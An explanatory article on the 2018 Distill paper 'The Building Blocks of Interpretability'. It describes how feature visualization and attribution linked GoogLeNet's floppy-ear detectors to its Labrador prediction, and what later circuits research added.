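# Floppy-ear detectors and GoogLeNet's Labrador prediction: "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018)

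## GoogLeNet and the two techniques the study combined

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) is an interactive article about how a neural network classifies photographs. Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and five co-authors published it on March 6, 2018 in Distill, an online journal of machine-learning research. It belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain in human terms what a trained network computes. Such a network passes numbers through a stack of layers, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions of weights that connect one layer to the next. A person can read all of these numbers and still not know why the network labeled a photograph "Labrador retriever".

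The article combined two techniques that researchers had mostly developed separately. Feature visualization produces a picture of what a unit in the network responds to. Attribution estimates how much a unit contributed to a particular output. Used together on a photograph of a dog and a cat, they linked floppy-ear detectors to the dog label and pointy-ear detectors to the cat label.

### How GoogLeNet classifies an image

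Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, introduced GoogLeNet, which won that year's ImageNet challenge. Entrants had about 1.2 million labelled training photographs and had to classify images into 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. GoogLeNet's five highest-scoring guesses left out the correct class on 6.67% of the test images, using predictions averaged over seven networks and 144 crops of each image. By the same measure, a single network using one crop per image had an error rate of 10.07% on the validation images. Later papers treat GoogLeNet as the first of a series. Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues (2016), in *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*, call it Inception-v1, and interpretability researchers usually call it InceptionV1.

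GoogLeNet takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A convolutional layer slides a set of small detectors across the image. Each detector is a grid of weights. At every position, it multiplies the numbers underneath by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Because the weights are the same at every position, a detector for a particular kind of edge responds to that edge anywhere in the image. Later convolutional layers do the same to the outputs of earlier layers. Occasional pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves the resolution of the grid.

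Most of GoogLeNet consists of nine "Inception modules". Each one runs detectors of three sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) side by side, along with a pooling branch, and stacks their outputs into one block. The sixth module matters most for the ear result. The 2014 paper lists it as inception (4d), and interpretability researchers call it mixed4d.

Its output is easiest to picture as a cube. Two sides of the cube are positions in the image and the third is the list of detectors, or channels. The published architecture gives mixed4d 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, and the arithmetic agrees: four halvings take 224 down to 14, and the four branches contribute 112, 288, 64 and 64 channels. The copy of the network behind the 2018 article also has 528 channels here, as its figures show in the lecture slides of Koop (2021), *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*. (The two are not identical throughout.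 For the earlier layer mixed4a the figures give 508 channels and the paper gives 512.)

Each cell of the cube holds one activation, the number that one neuron outputs for this image. Layer mixed4d alone has 103,488 activations. The 528 channel values at a single position describe everything the layer detected at that spot. The values of a single channel across all positions form a coarse 14-by-14 map of where in the photograph that detector responded.

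Three more modules follow. The last of them outputs 1,024 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, and the network averages each channel over its 49 positions. A final linear layer turns these 1,024 averages $h_k$ into 1,000 class scores, the logits:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,h_k + b_c$$

Here $w_{ck}$ is the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$.

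For a channel in the last layer, one can look up the weight that determines how much it counts towards "Labrador retriever". No single weight gives the total effect of a channel in mixed4d, because its activations pass through three modules and a pooling step before they reach a logit.

During training, Szegedy and colleagues attached a small extra classifier to mixed4d and another to mixed4a, and added their errors to the training objective at a weight of 0.3. They discarded both classifiers afterwards. The classifiers were meant to make the middle layers better at telling classes apart, so it is not very surprising that mixed4d contains features specific enough to separate dogs from cats.

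### Feature visualization

An activation value on its own is nearly useless to a reader. In a Google blog post of the same title that accompanied the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) give the example of learning that "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which does not help even an expert. Feature visualization pairs the number with a picture.

The method works because a network is differentiable: for any pixel, one can calculate how a tiny change to it would change any activation further up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the procedure for GoogLeNet, which for a single channel goes like this:

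1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and take the chosen channel's activation across all positions.
3. Calculate the gradient, meaning the direction in which to change each pixel so that this activation rises fastest.
4. Move every pixel a little in that direction, leaving the network's weights alone.
5. Repeat, in their case 2,560 times.

Written as a formula, the procedure looks for the image

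$$I^* = \arg\max_I \Big[ \sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,z}(I) - \lambda R(I) \Big]$$

where $a_{x,y,z}$ is the activation of channel $z$ at position $(x,y)$, and $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images with strength $\lambda$. The idea was not new in 2017. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, credit it to Erhan and colleagues in 2009, and used it themselves to make pictures of whole ImageNet classes by maximizing a logit. They chose the logit over the probability because an optimizer can raise a probability just by pushing the other classes down.

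Without the penalty or something that does the same job, the procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless texture that activates the channel strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully understand why, though pooling layers seem to be partly responsible, since they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Preventing this texture is called "regularization" here, and it takes most of the skill. One method penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also suppresses real edges. Another trains a second network on real photographs and allows only images that this network could generate. The results look almost photographic, but nobody can be sure which parts came from the network under study and which from the second network.

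"Feature Visualization" (2017) relied mainly on a lighter method, which randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees before each optimization step. This suppresses patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment but preserves features such as ears. The paper also optimized the image's spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of raw pixels.

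The tutorial for Lucid, the code library released with the 2018 article, shows that random shifts lower the score an image reaches. For channel 476 of mixed4a, 512 steps without any transformations reach a score of about 2,420, while the tutorial's strongest set of transformations gives about 1,196. So a legible picture is roughly the best image among those that still activate the channel after being shifted slightly, rather than the image that activates it most. That restriction is a human choice about which images count as meaningful.

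The 2017 article argues for optimizing an image, rather than collecting the training photographs that activate a channel most, because photographs mix causes with things that merely accompany them. It shows several channels of mixed4a both ways. The top photographs for one are of baseballs, and the optimized image suggests that the channel responds to the stripes of the stitching. Another looks like a detector of animal faces in the photographs, but its optimized image shows mostly snouts. The problem is worse for floppy ears, because in photographs they nearly always come attached to a dog. A set of top photographs could not easily distinguish an ear detector from a dog detector, whereas optimization starts from noise and should add the rest of the dog only if doing so raises the activation.

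The researchers acknowledge that photographs have one clear advantage. They show the whole range of things that activate a channel, weakly or strongly, while optimization tends to return one extreme example. One optimized image for a channel in mixed4a looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimized several images at once to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. One photograph that activated this channel showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of fur. A few neurons fit no single description, such as one in mixed4e that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

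The pictures progress through the network from edges in the first layer to textures, patterns, parts of objects, and, in mixed4d and mixed4e, something close to whole objects. More recent work with a different tool, the sparse autoencoder, suggests the same about mixed4d. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies one to each branch of GoogLeNet's modules and reports that the features in the 5×5 branch of mixed4d seem to be specific to particular animal species.

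Feature visualization is still in use, and *SALVE* (2025) applies the noise-to-image method to sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. But the technique works less well on newer architectures. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that the 2017 method produces highly repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on ResNet50 and a large vision transformer. Their own method makes the image's internal activations match those of real photographs. This produces clearer pictures but brings back some of the correlations that optimization was supposed to keep out, such as grass in the picture for a bird's-beak neuron. They add a relevance weighting to filter out these correlations.

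### Attribution and the saliency map

Attribution estimates how much a floppy-ear channel affected the network's answer, which a visualization of the channel does not show. A neuron can activate strongly on a photograph but hardly affect the answer if later layers give it little weight.

Its most common form in 2018 was the saliency map, a heat map laid over the photograph to mark the pixels that mattered for the chosen class. Simonyan and colleagues introduced the basic version in the same 2013 paper as their class pictures. Near a given photograph $I_0$, they approximate the logit by a straight-line function of the pixels:

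$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is again a gradient with respect to the pixels. Feature visualization repeatedly adjusts an image along such a gradient, while this method computes it once and displays it. Each pixel's value on the map is the largest absolute entry of $w$ among its three colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

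These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues' network had never been trained on object locations. However, taking absolute values discards the sign, so the maps cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

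Olah and colleagues objected to pixel saliency maps for two reasons. First, a pixel's meaning depends almost entirely on its neighbours, its value changes with brightness and contrast even when the dog is the same, and it is very far from a concept like "Labrador retriever". Second, a map covers only one class at a time and offers no way to examine a point more closely. If the Labrador map lights up around the dog's head, the reader still does not know whether the ear, the snout or the fur led to the prediction, because that information is in the hidden layers, which the map does not show.

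"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" applied attribution inside the network, to estimate whether a floppy ear detected at a given position mattered for "Labrador retriever", rather than whether the colour of a pixel did. It used a simple linear approximation, similar to the one above. It acknowledged that no attribution method then available seemed quite right, but said the choice did not matter for its purposes because a better method could be swapped in later. That is fair for an article about designing interfaces. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to cite the ear result as a fact about GoogLeNet, because the claim that ears support a label is only as reliable as the attribution method behind it.

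### What the 2017 article left open

The visual technique dates from June 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, turned noise into images of bananas and of dumbbells with a weightlifter's arm attached. They also amplified whatever a chosen layer responded to in ordinary photographs. Two weeks later they released the code as DeepDream, which became popular for making psychedelic art. The 2017 article applied the same method to individual channels and published an image for every channel from mixed3a upwards.

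Feature visualization showed what GoogLeNet's parts respond to, but not how they affect the network's decisions. Olah and Satyanarayan asked, "how do these neurons actually connect to what the network does in practice?" Saliency maps measured effects on a decision, but could express them only in pixels. To address both limitations, the study attributed decisions to channels and showed a feature visualization in place of each channel's number.

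"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses GoogLeNet because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and the Lucid notebook on this part of the article adds, "We don't know why this is". This was an impression from looking at a great many pictures, so the ear result comes from a network chosen partly because such results were easy to find in it. Accuracy was not the reason for the choice. By 2016 Google's own Inception-v4 had a top-5 error of 5.0% on a single crop, about half of GoogLeNet's. The article comes with code for trying the method on other models. For networks with more entangled neurons, the notebook suggests working with groups of neurons instead of single ones.

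## How the 2018 study linked ear detectors to the Labrador score

The ear result comes from a single photograph of a puppy and a kitten. For *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the researchers ran the photograph through GoogLeNet and divided the activations of its hidden layers in four ways: into single neurons, positions, channels, and computed groups that mix positions with channels. They built an interactive display for each. The single-neuron display shows only what the network detected, while the other three also estimate how much each piece raised or lowered the class scores.

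### Semantic dictionaries

The researchers call the display of single neurons a semantic dictionary. It covers one position in the photograph at a time. Their code picks the four largest of the 528 channel values at that position in mixed4d and shows each next to a feature visualization of its channel. In an example that Koop reproduces, the largest values at one position are 886, 599, 328 and 303. The visualizations do not depend on the photograph, so the researchers could make them once for every channel, which takes a few hours on a graphics processor.

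Many of the pictures resemble things people have names for, such as floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. In *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks*, a post for a general audience, Olah (2018) wrote that the network has "some floppy ear detectors that really like this dog".

The researchers preferred pictures to names because names omit detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the ear's droopiness, length, and surroundings. The surroundings matter for interpreting the result. If a channel responds strongly only when some of the head around an ear is visible, it is partly a head detector, which the name "floppy ear" omits.

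The researchers visualized everything the network detected at a position in one image, rather than showing four channels separately. They optimized the image so that its activations had the largest possible dot product with all 528 values at that position. Doing this for all 196 positions gives a mosaic of the whole photograph as mixed4d represents it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also scales each tile by the overall strength of the activations there.

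Some of the smoothness in these mosaics comes from the method used to draw them. According to *Activation Grids*, a code notebook released with the article, optimizing each tile independently often gives incoherent results, with some dog snouts facing left and others right. The improved version lets positions with similar activations share part of their image.

### From activations to contributions

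To estimate a neuron's effect on a class score, the researchers multiplied its activation by the gradient of that score with respect to the activation. For the neuron at position $(x,y)$ in channel $z$, and for class $c$, this gives

$$A^{(c)}_{x,y,z} = a_{x,y,z}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_{x,y,z}}$$

where $S_c$ is the logit. A neuron with an activation of 500 and a gradient of 0.002, for instance, gets an attribution of 1, meaning that it adds an estimated one unit to the logit. A negative gradient makes the attribution negative, so unlike the saliency maps of 2013, this method separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

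The product has a more exact meaning in GoogLeNet than it would in many other networks. In the architecture that Szegedy and colleagues published, the trained network uses only convolutions, max pooling, an averaging step and a final linear layer between mixed4d and the logits. (Dropout, which switches off random values, is active only during training.) These steps only multiply by fixed weights and add the results and constants, except that detectors replace negative totals with zero and max pooling keeps only the largest values.

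For a given photograph, then, every detector above mixed4d is either on or off, and every pooling window has a winner. As long as none of these change, the logit is a weighted sum of mixed4d's activations plus a constant:

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y,z} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_{x,y,z}}\,a_{x,y,z} + \beta_c$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron's attribution, so the attributions of all 103,488 neurons add up to the logit minus $\beta_c$, the part of the score that comes from the constants in the later layers. A different photograph switches on different detectors, which changes the weights and $\beta_c$, so the logit is a piecewise linear function.

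So the method divides up the actual score, except for the constant. But setting a channel to zero would not necessarily change the logit by exactly that channel's attribution, because a change that large could switch other detectors on or off.

Because attributions add up, one can total them in whatever way is useful. Adding over channels gives the contribution of a position, and adding over positions gives the contribution of a channel:

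$$A^{(c)}_{x,y} = \sum_z A^{(c)}_{x,y,z} \qquad\qquad A^{(c)}_{z} = \sum_{x,y} A^{(c)}_{x,y,z}$$

To compare two classes, one subtracts their attributions:

$$A^{(\text{Labrador})}_{z} - A^{(\text{tiger cat})}_{z}$$

Under the softmax function, the ratio of two classes' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits, so the other classes' logits don't affect the ratio. A channel that adds 1 to this difference multiplies the odds of "Labrador retriever" over "tiger cat" by about 2.7.

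### Attribution to positions

The display for positions is a saliency map drawn on a hidden layer instead of on the pixels. The researchers estimated each position's contribution to all 1,000 classes, then compressed these estimates into a few colours so that one map could cover many classes. One colour represents a group of classes led by Labrador retriever, golden retriever and beagle, and another represents a group led by tiger, tiger cat and lynx. Pointing at a position shows the classes it contributes to most.

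The calculation also works between two hidden layers if the activations at a position in the later layer replace the logit. A reader can then pick a spot in mixed4d and see which parts of mixed4a contributed to it.

In the caption, the researchers report that the floppy ear, the dog's snout and the cat's head "do mostly what you expect". The exception is the lower part of the snout, which at mixed4d supports "tennis ball" and "Granny Smith apple". Perhaps many training photographs of tennis balls show one in a dog's mouth, though the researchers don't test this. The unexpected result is some reassurance about the method, because if the maps only ever showed dog parts supporting dog classes, it would be hard to tell whether they reflected the network or just the contents of the photograph.

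Maps of positions needed an extra correction because GoogLeNet has a max-pooling layer between mixed4d and the logits. The layer's windows cover 3 by 3 positions and move two positions at a time, so they overlap, and a position can fall inside one, two or four of them depending only on where it lies on the grid. Only the largest activation in each window receives any gradient. Two neighbouring positions on the same ear with nearly equal activations can therefore get very different attributions, which makes the map look like a noisy checkerboard.

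Strided convolutions, which also skip positions, cause a similar problem. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues demonstrate this in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) with a 16-by-16 image of identical pixels. They move a 2-by-2 detector with weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1 across the image two pixels at a time. The gradient is −1 at one pixel in each 2-by-2 block and 1 at the other three, so identical pixels get different gradients.

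For GoogLeNet, the researchers changed how gradients pass backwards through max pooling. They shared the gradient among a window's inputs in proportion to their activations, instead of giving it all to the largest. If a window contains activations of 10, 9 and 1 and is otherwise zero, the ordinary gradient goes entirely to the 10, while the relaxed version gives the three inputs 50%, 45% and 5%. A question on a forum for users of the PyTorch library, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, includes code for this kind of relaxation. When calculating gradients, the code replaces the maximum with the average of the squared activations divided by the average activation. That ratio is close to the maximum when one value dominates, but its gradient is only roughly proportional to the activations.

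The researchers also cancelled out the remaining checkerboard pattern, a step that Herdt and colleagues describe as Gaussian blurring. Herdt and colleagues instead tried to remove the source of the noise by replacing the strided convolutions in several networks with smoother substitutes trained to give the same outputs. This reduced the variation between neighbouring points of the gradient maps by 31.5% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 0.17 percentage points. Their networks downsample with convolutions, so the figures do not apply directly to GoogLeNet's max pooling, but they suggest that much of the roughness in such maps is an artefact of downsampling.

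The relaxed gradient is not GoogLeNet's actual gradient, so attributions calculated with it need not add up to the logit minus a constant. The researchers used it only for maps of positions, presumably because summing a channel's attributions over all 196 positions averages out most of the noise.

### The opening figure: floppy ears against pointy ears

A map of positions can show that the area around the dog's ear supports "Labrador retriever", but it adds together the many channels active there. Attribution to channels separates them. The researchers use it in the figure at the top of the article to compare "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" at mixed4d.

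The figure shows six of the layer's 528 channels: the three that most favour the dog label over the cat label, and the three that most favour the cat label over the dog label. For each channel, it gives a feature visualization, the attribution to each class, and the difference between the two attributions, which the researchers call "net evidence". Koop's slides preserve the values.

| Channel | For "Labrador retriever" | For "tiger cat" | Net evidence |
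|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador 1 | 1.22 | −0.40 | 1.63 for Labrador |
| Labrador 2 | 1.24 | −0.27 | 1.51 for Labrador |
| Labrador 3 | 1.32 | 0.13 | 1.19 for Labrador |
| Cat 1 | −0.70 | 0.62 | 1.32 for tiger cat |
| Cat 2 | −1.24 | 0.30 | 1.54 for tiger cat |
| Cat 3 | −0.43 | 1.29 | 1.72 for tiger cat |

The numbers are rounded, so 1.22 plus 0.40 appears as 1.63. According to the caption, "several floppy ear detectors seem to be important when distinguishing dogs", whereas the network uses pointy ears to classify "tiger cat". Pointing at a channel shows a map of where in the photograph it had its effect.

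If the linear estimate holds, a net evidence of 1.63 multiplies the odds of Labrador over tiger cat by about five. A channel can support tiger cat by raising the tiger-cat score or by lowering the Labrador score, and the table shows these effects in separate columns. The channel labelled Cat 2 adds only 0.30 to the tiger-cat score, and most of its net evidence comes from lowering the Labrador score by 1.24. Cat 3 has similar net evidence, but most of it comes from adding 1.29 to the tiger-cat score.

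The comparison with "tiger cat" also limits what the ears can explain. Golden retrievers and beagles have floppy ears too, and in the blog post that accompanied *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan describe a floppy ear as increasing the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". A feature that raises both scores by the same amount doesn't change which is higher. The figure is evidence about why GoogLeNet scored a dog label above a cat label. Explaining why it predicted this breed would require another comparison, such as Labrador against golden retriever.

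The figure offers a worked example as evidence. The researchers chose the photograph, the layer and the pair of classes, and they judged by eye that the pictures show ears. They did not count how often floppy-ear channels support dog classes across many photographs, or give an error rate for the method. They also did not remove the ear channels and rerun the network, which would have tested the causal claim directly. They report no user study, so it is unknown whether using the displays gave people a more accurate idea of the network. Readers can switch to other photographs, but the researchers selected those too. The researchers acknowledge much of this. They call the interfaces "speculative" and discuss doubts about both techniques, which later experiments examined.

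The researchers extended channel attribution to five layers, from mixed3b to mixed4d. The display shows the three channels in each layer that most support "Labrador retriever", and clicking on one shows the earlier channels that contributed to it. But three out of 528 channels is a small selection, and the researchers estimated that going through the many channels with slight effects would take hours.

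### Neuron groups

Adding up a channel over all positions loses the location, while the total for a position over all channels doesn't show which features contributed. Keeping every neuron separate preserves both but leaves over 100,000 numbers at mixed4d alone. For the fourth display, the researchers looked for a small number of neuron groups that would keep both the location and the feature.

They began by flattening the cube of activations into a table $M$ with 196 rows, one for each position, and 528 columns, one for each channel. Then they approximated it as the product of two much smaller tables:

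$$M \approx UV, \qquad U \text{ is } 196 \times 6, \quad V \text{ is } 6 \times 528$$

Each of the six groups has a column in $U$, which lists how strongly the group is present at each position, and a row in $V$, which lists how much of each channel it contains. Together, $U$ and $V$ contain 4,344 numbers, compared with 103,488 in $M$. The method, non-negative matrix factorization, searches for the $U$ and $V$ that reproduce $M$ with the smallest squared error without using negative entries. This condition suits GoogLeNet because its activations are never negative. It also means that groups can add to one another but cannot cancel. The researchers found that the condition made the groups a less efficient summary but easier to interpret.

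A row of $V$ is a direction in the space of channels, so feature visualization can produce a picture of it just as it does for a single channel. Attribution works as before. Multiplying a group's column of $U$ by its row of $V$ gives a cube of activations, and multiplying that cube by the gradient, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the group's contribution to a class:

$$A^{(c)}_{i} = \sum_{x,y,z} U_{(x,y),i}\,V_{i,z}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_{x,y,z}}$$

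The groups apply to one photograph only. $U$ records where things are in that photograph, and $V$ records which channels tend to be active together in it. In a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, ear and fur channels might always occur together and end up in one group, while a photograph of a fur coat would need different groups. The researchers advise against reusing groups and calculate a new set for each image. Unlike a finding about a channel, a finding about "group 2" therefore cannot be checked on a second photograph.

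The researchers also chose the number of groups and which table to factorize. Their code uses six groups for the dog and cat, and five for a photograph of flowers. They factorized the activations, so the groups describe what the network detected. Factorizing the attributions instead would give more weight to whatever most affected the scores.

For the dog-and-cat photograph, the code orders the six groups from left to right by where each is strongest and prints their contributions to the two classes. The last column and bottom row below are differences and totals calculated from those numbers.

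| Group, left to right | "Labrador retriever" | "Tiger cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |
| Total | 4.37 | −0.17 | 4.54 |

Groups 1 and 2 account for most of the lead of "Labrador retriever" over "tiger cat". Group 3 lowers both scores, but it lowers the tiger-cat score more, so it also favours "Labrador retriever". Group 4 raises both scores about equally and has almost no effect on the difference between them. Group 6 favours "tiger cat", mostly by lowering the Labrador score. The groups are not named in the printout, so it is impossible to tell from these numbers alone whether any of them represents an ear.

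A difference of 4.54 would mean that GoogLeNet assigned "Labrador retriever" about 94 times the probability of "tiger cat" if $\beta_c$ were the same for both classes and the six groups reproduced the activations perfectly, but neither condition is likely to hold exactly. The article's version of the figure also has different values, starting with 2.249 for group 1 and "Labrador retriever", where the code prints 3.75. This might be because non-negative matrix factorization can have more than one solution, so two runs may divide the same activations differently.

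In the opening figure, the three Labrador channels add 4.33 to the dog's lead and the three cat channels subtract 4.58, so together the six slightly favour the cat. If the approximate total lead of 4.5 at mixed4d is right, the other 522 channels must supply slightly more than that. Some of those may also be floppy-ear detectors, but the figure doesn't show them.

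## What later circuits research added

### A million photographs instead of one

The ear result could be an accident of one photograph. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues addressed this in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a follow-up that shares four of the 2018 paper's seven authors. They ran one million ImageNet training images through GoogLeNet and kept the activations at one randomly chosen position in each. At mixed4d, this gives a million lists of 528 numbers. They used the UMAP algorithm to arrange the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell, and made a feature visualization of each average. The resulting "activation atlas" has regions of animal ears, plants, buildings and food.

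They also calculated attributions for each list, using the 2018 formula with its relaxed gradient for max pooling, and averaged them within each cell. A cell's label is therefore the class that this kind of activation supports on average across many surroundings. At mixed4d, the cells that support "fireboat" form separate clusters of windows, cranes and water, and the window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly. In the early layers the averages are tiny, since a texture is weak evidence for a class without its context.

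The atlas addresses the reliance on a single photograph, but only for combinations of channels. Each cell combines all the channels active at a position, so the atlas can't show what one floppy-ear channel usually does. Its results are also still linear estimates, even though they average a million of them.

Changing the photographs gives better evidence. When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found a feature on the shark side that seemed to respond both to the red stitching of a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the top prediction became "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Similarly, noodles pushed the prediction from "frying pan" towards "wok". In *Introducing Activation Atlases*, Olah describes the noodles as correlated with the right answer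 but not a cause of it.

The researchers tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images. The patches switched the prediction to the intended class in about two in five images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise to check that the original patches weren't working merely by covering up the object.

These tests don't depend on the attributions being right, because the researchers reran the network. But they picked the examples, and they note that many comparisons produce no working patch. None of the three pairs of classes they discuss involves ears. A pasted baseball also changes many channels at once, so a successful patch doesn't confirm the attribution of any one channel.

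### From attributions to weights

An attribution changes with the photograph, whereas the weights of a trained network are the same for every photograph. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed explaining GoogLeNet through its weights, and made three claims about neural networks in general:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. Each one corresponds to a direction, meaning a combination of neurons in a layer, and often to a single neuron.
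2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

"Zoom In" calls its three claims speculative and compares them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. It gives floppy-ear detectors as an example of a feature, and lists ears among the features whose existence many researchers doubt. Its evidence for the third claim is anecdotal and covers only simple features such as curve detectors, which appear in GoogLeNet and three other networks.

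Olah and colleagues made their most thorough case for the curve detectors. They optimized images to activate the detectors, collected photographs that activated them, and tested them on artificial curves. They also rotated photographs and saw one detector's response fade as the next became active. They examined the weights into and out of the detectors, then set weights by hand to build their own, which behaved much like the originals. The published evidence for the ear detectors is much thinner, consisting mainly of feature visualizations, along with attributions on selected photographs.

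The closest thing to an ear circuit in *Zoom In* is a circuit for dog heads, which spans four layers. It works roughly as follows:

1. Some channels detect parts of a dog's head facing left, and mirror-image channels detect the same parts facing right.
2. Over three layers, each pathway builds up more complete detectors for its own direction. One stage is a "head with neck" detector, whose weights are positive for a head only on the correct side of the neck.
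3. At each step, the two pathways inhibit each other through negative weights, which sharpens the difference between left and right.
4. Later channels take positive input from both pathways, and so respond to a dog's head facing either way.

The final step aligns the two pathways as it combines them. The positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, so the snout ends up at the same point whichever way the dog faces. Olah and colleagues found this surprising, because training could have produced something much cruder, such as a detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They add that more direct connections run from detectors for parts of the head to the later detectors, bypassing the two pathways.

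GoogLeNet seems to assemble dog detectors from parts, but the parts *Zoom In* names are eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The paper doesn't trace the weights from floppy-ear detectors to dog-head detectors, or from dog-head detectors to the "Labrador retriever" class.

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe how to read weights like these and acknowledge taking many of their methods from the 2018 article. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. This array is no easier to read than a cube of activations, and the same displays help with both.

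| 2018 display of activations | 2021 display of weights |
|---|---|
| An activation next to a picture of its channel | A small grid of weights next to pictures of the two channels it connects |
| One picture for all activations at a position in the photograph | One picture for all of a detector's weights at a position |
| Neuron groups, from factorizing the activations | Groups of input channels, from factorizing the weights |

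For a car detector, the second kind of display shows windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones. Using the third kind, Voss and colleagues found that two groups of inputs, one for fine detail and one for coarse, account for much of the behaviour of six detectors in an early layer.

For units that are several layers apart, such as a channel in mixed4d and a logit, Voss and colleagues use "expanded weights". They remove the nonlinear operations between the layers, or replace them with the nearest linear ones, and calculate the gradient through what is left. Applied to an ear channel and a class, this would be

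$$W^{(c)}_{x,y,z} = \frac{\partial \tilde S_c}{\partial a_{x,y,z}}$$

where $\tilde S_c$ is the logit in the simplified network. Unlike the 2018 attribution, an expanded weight leaves out the activation, and its gradient no longer depends on the photograph.

The simplification can hide real effects. Channel 345 of mixed3b detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. An earlier neuron that responds to fine texture therefore excites it by one route and inhibits it by another. These effects cancel in the expanded weight, which is near zero even though the earlier neuron strongly influences the channel. The same could easily happen between mixed4d and "Labrador retriever". The 2018 gradient avoids this problem but applies to only one photograph at a time.

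### Removing a detector and rerunning the network

*Zoom In* argues that claims about circuits can be proved wrong, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights are changed. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah gives the example that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

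This edit is the closest to the ear result, because it removes a detector for an animal's body part and changes the classification in the predicted direction. However, the slide's text gives no numbers, and it doesn't show how many animals were misclassified or as what. The evidence is also about heads and necks, and a network could depend heavily on a head-and-neck detector while hardly using the ears.

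In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited a different kind of network and measured the effects more fully. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where a character dodges buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The network chooses moves and estimates its chance of completing the level. The researchers attributed this estimate to a hidden layer with 32 channels, then factorized the attributions, as the 2018 study had done with activations, to find features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies.

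They changed the 2018 method in three ways. First, they factorized the attributions instead of the activations. Second, they used a few thousand game images together, so their features apply beyond a single image. Third, they used a method called integrated gradients. If $F$ is the function from the hidden layer's activations $a$ to the output, the attribution of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

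This method averages the gradient as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values, rather than taking it only at the end. The attributions sum exactly to $F(a) - F(0)$.

To blind the agent to a feature with direction $v$, Hilton and colleagues multiplied the next layer's weights by $I - vv^{\top}/\lVert v\rVert^2$, which cancels any activation along $v$. The features lay close to single channels, so this was nearly the same as deleting one channel. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage that it failed because of each hazard:

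| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

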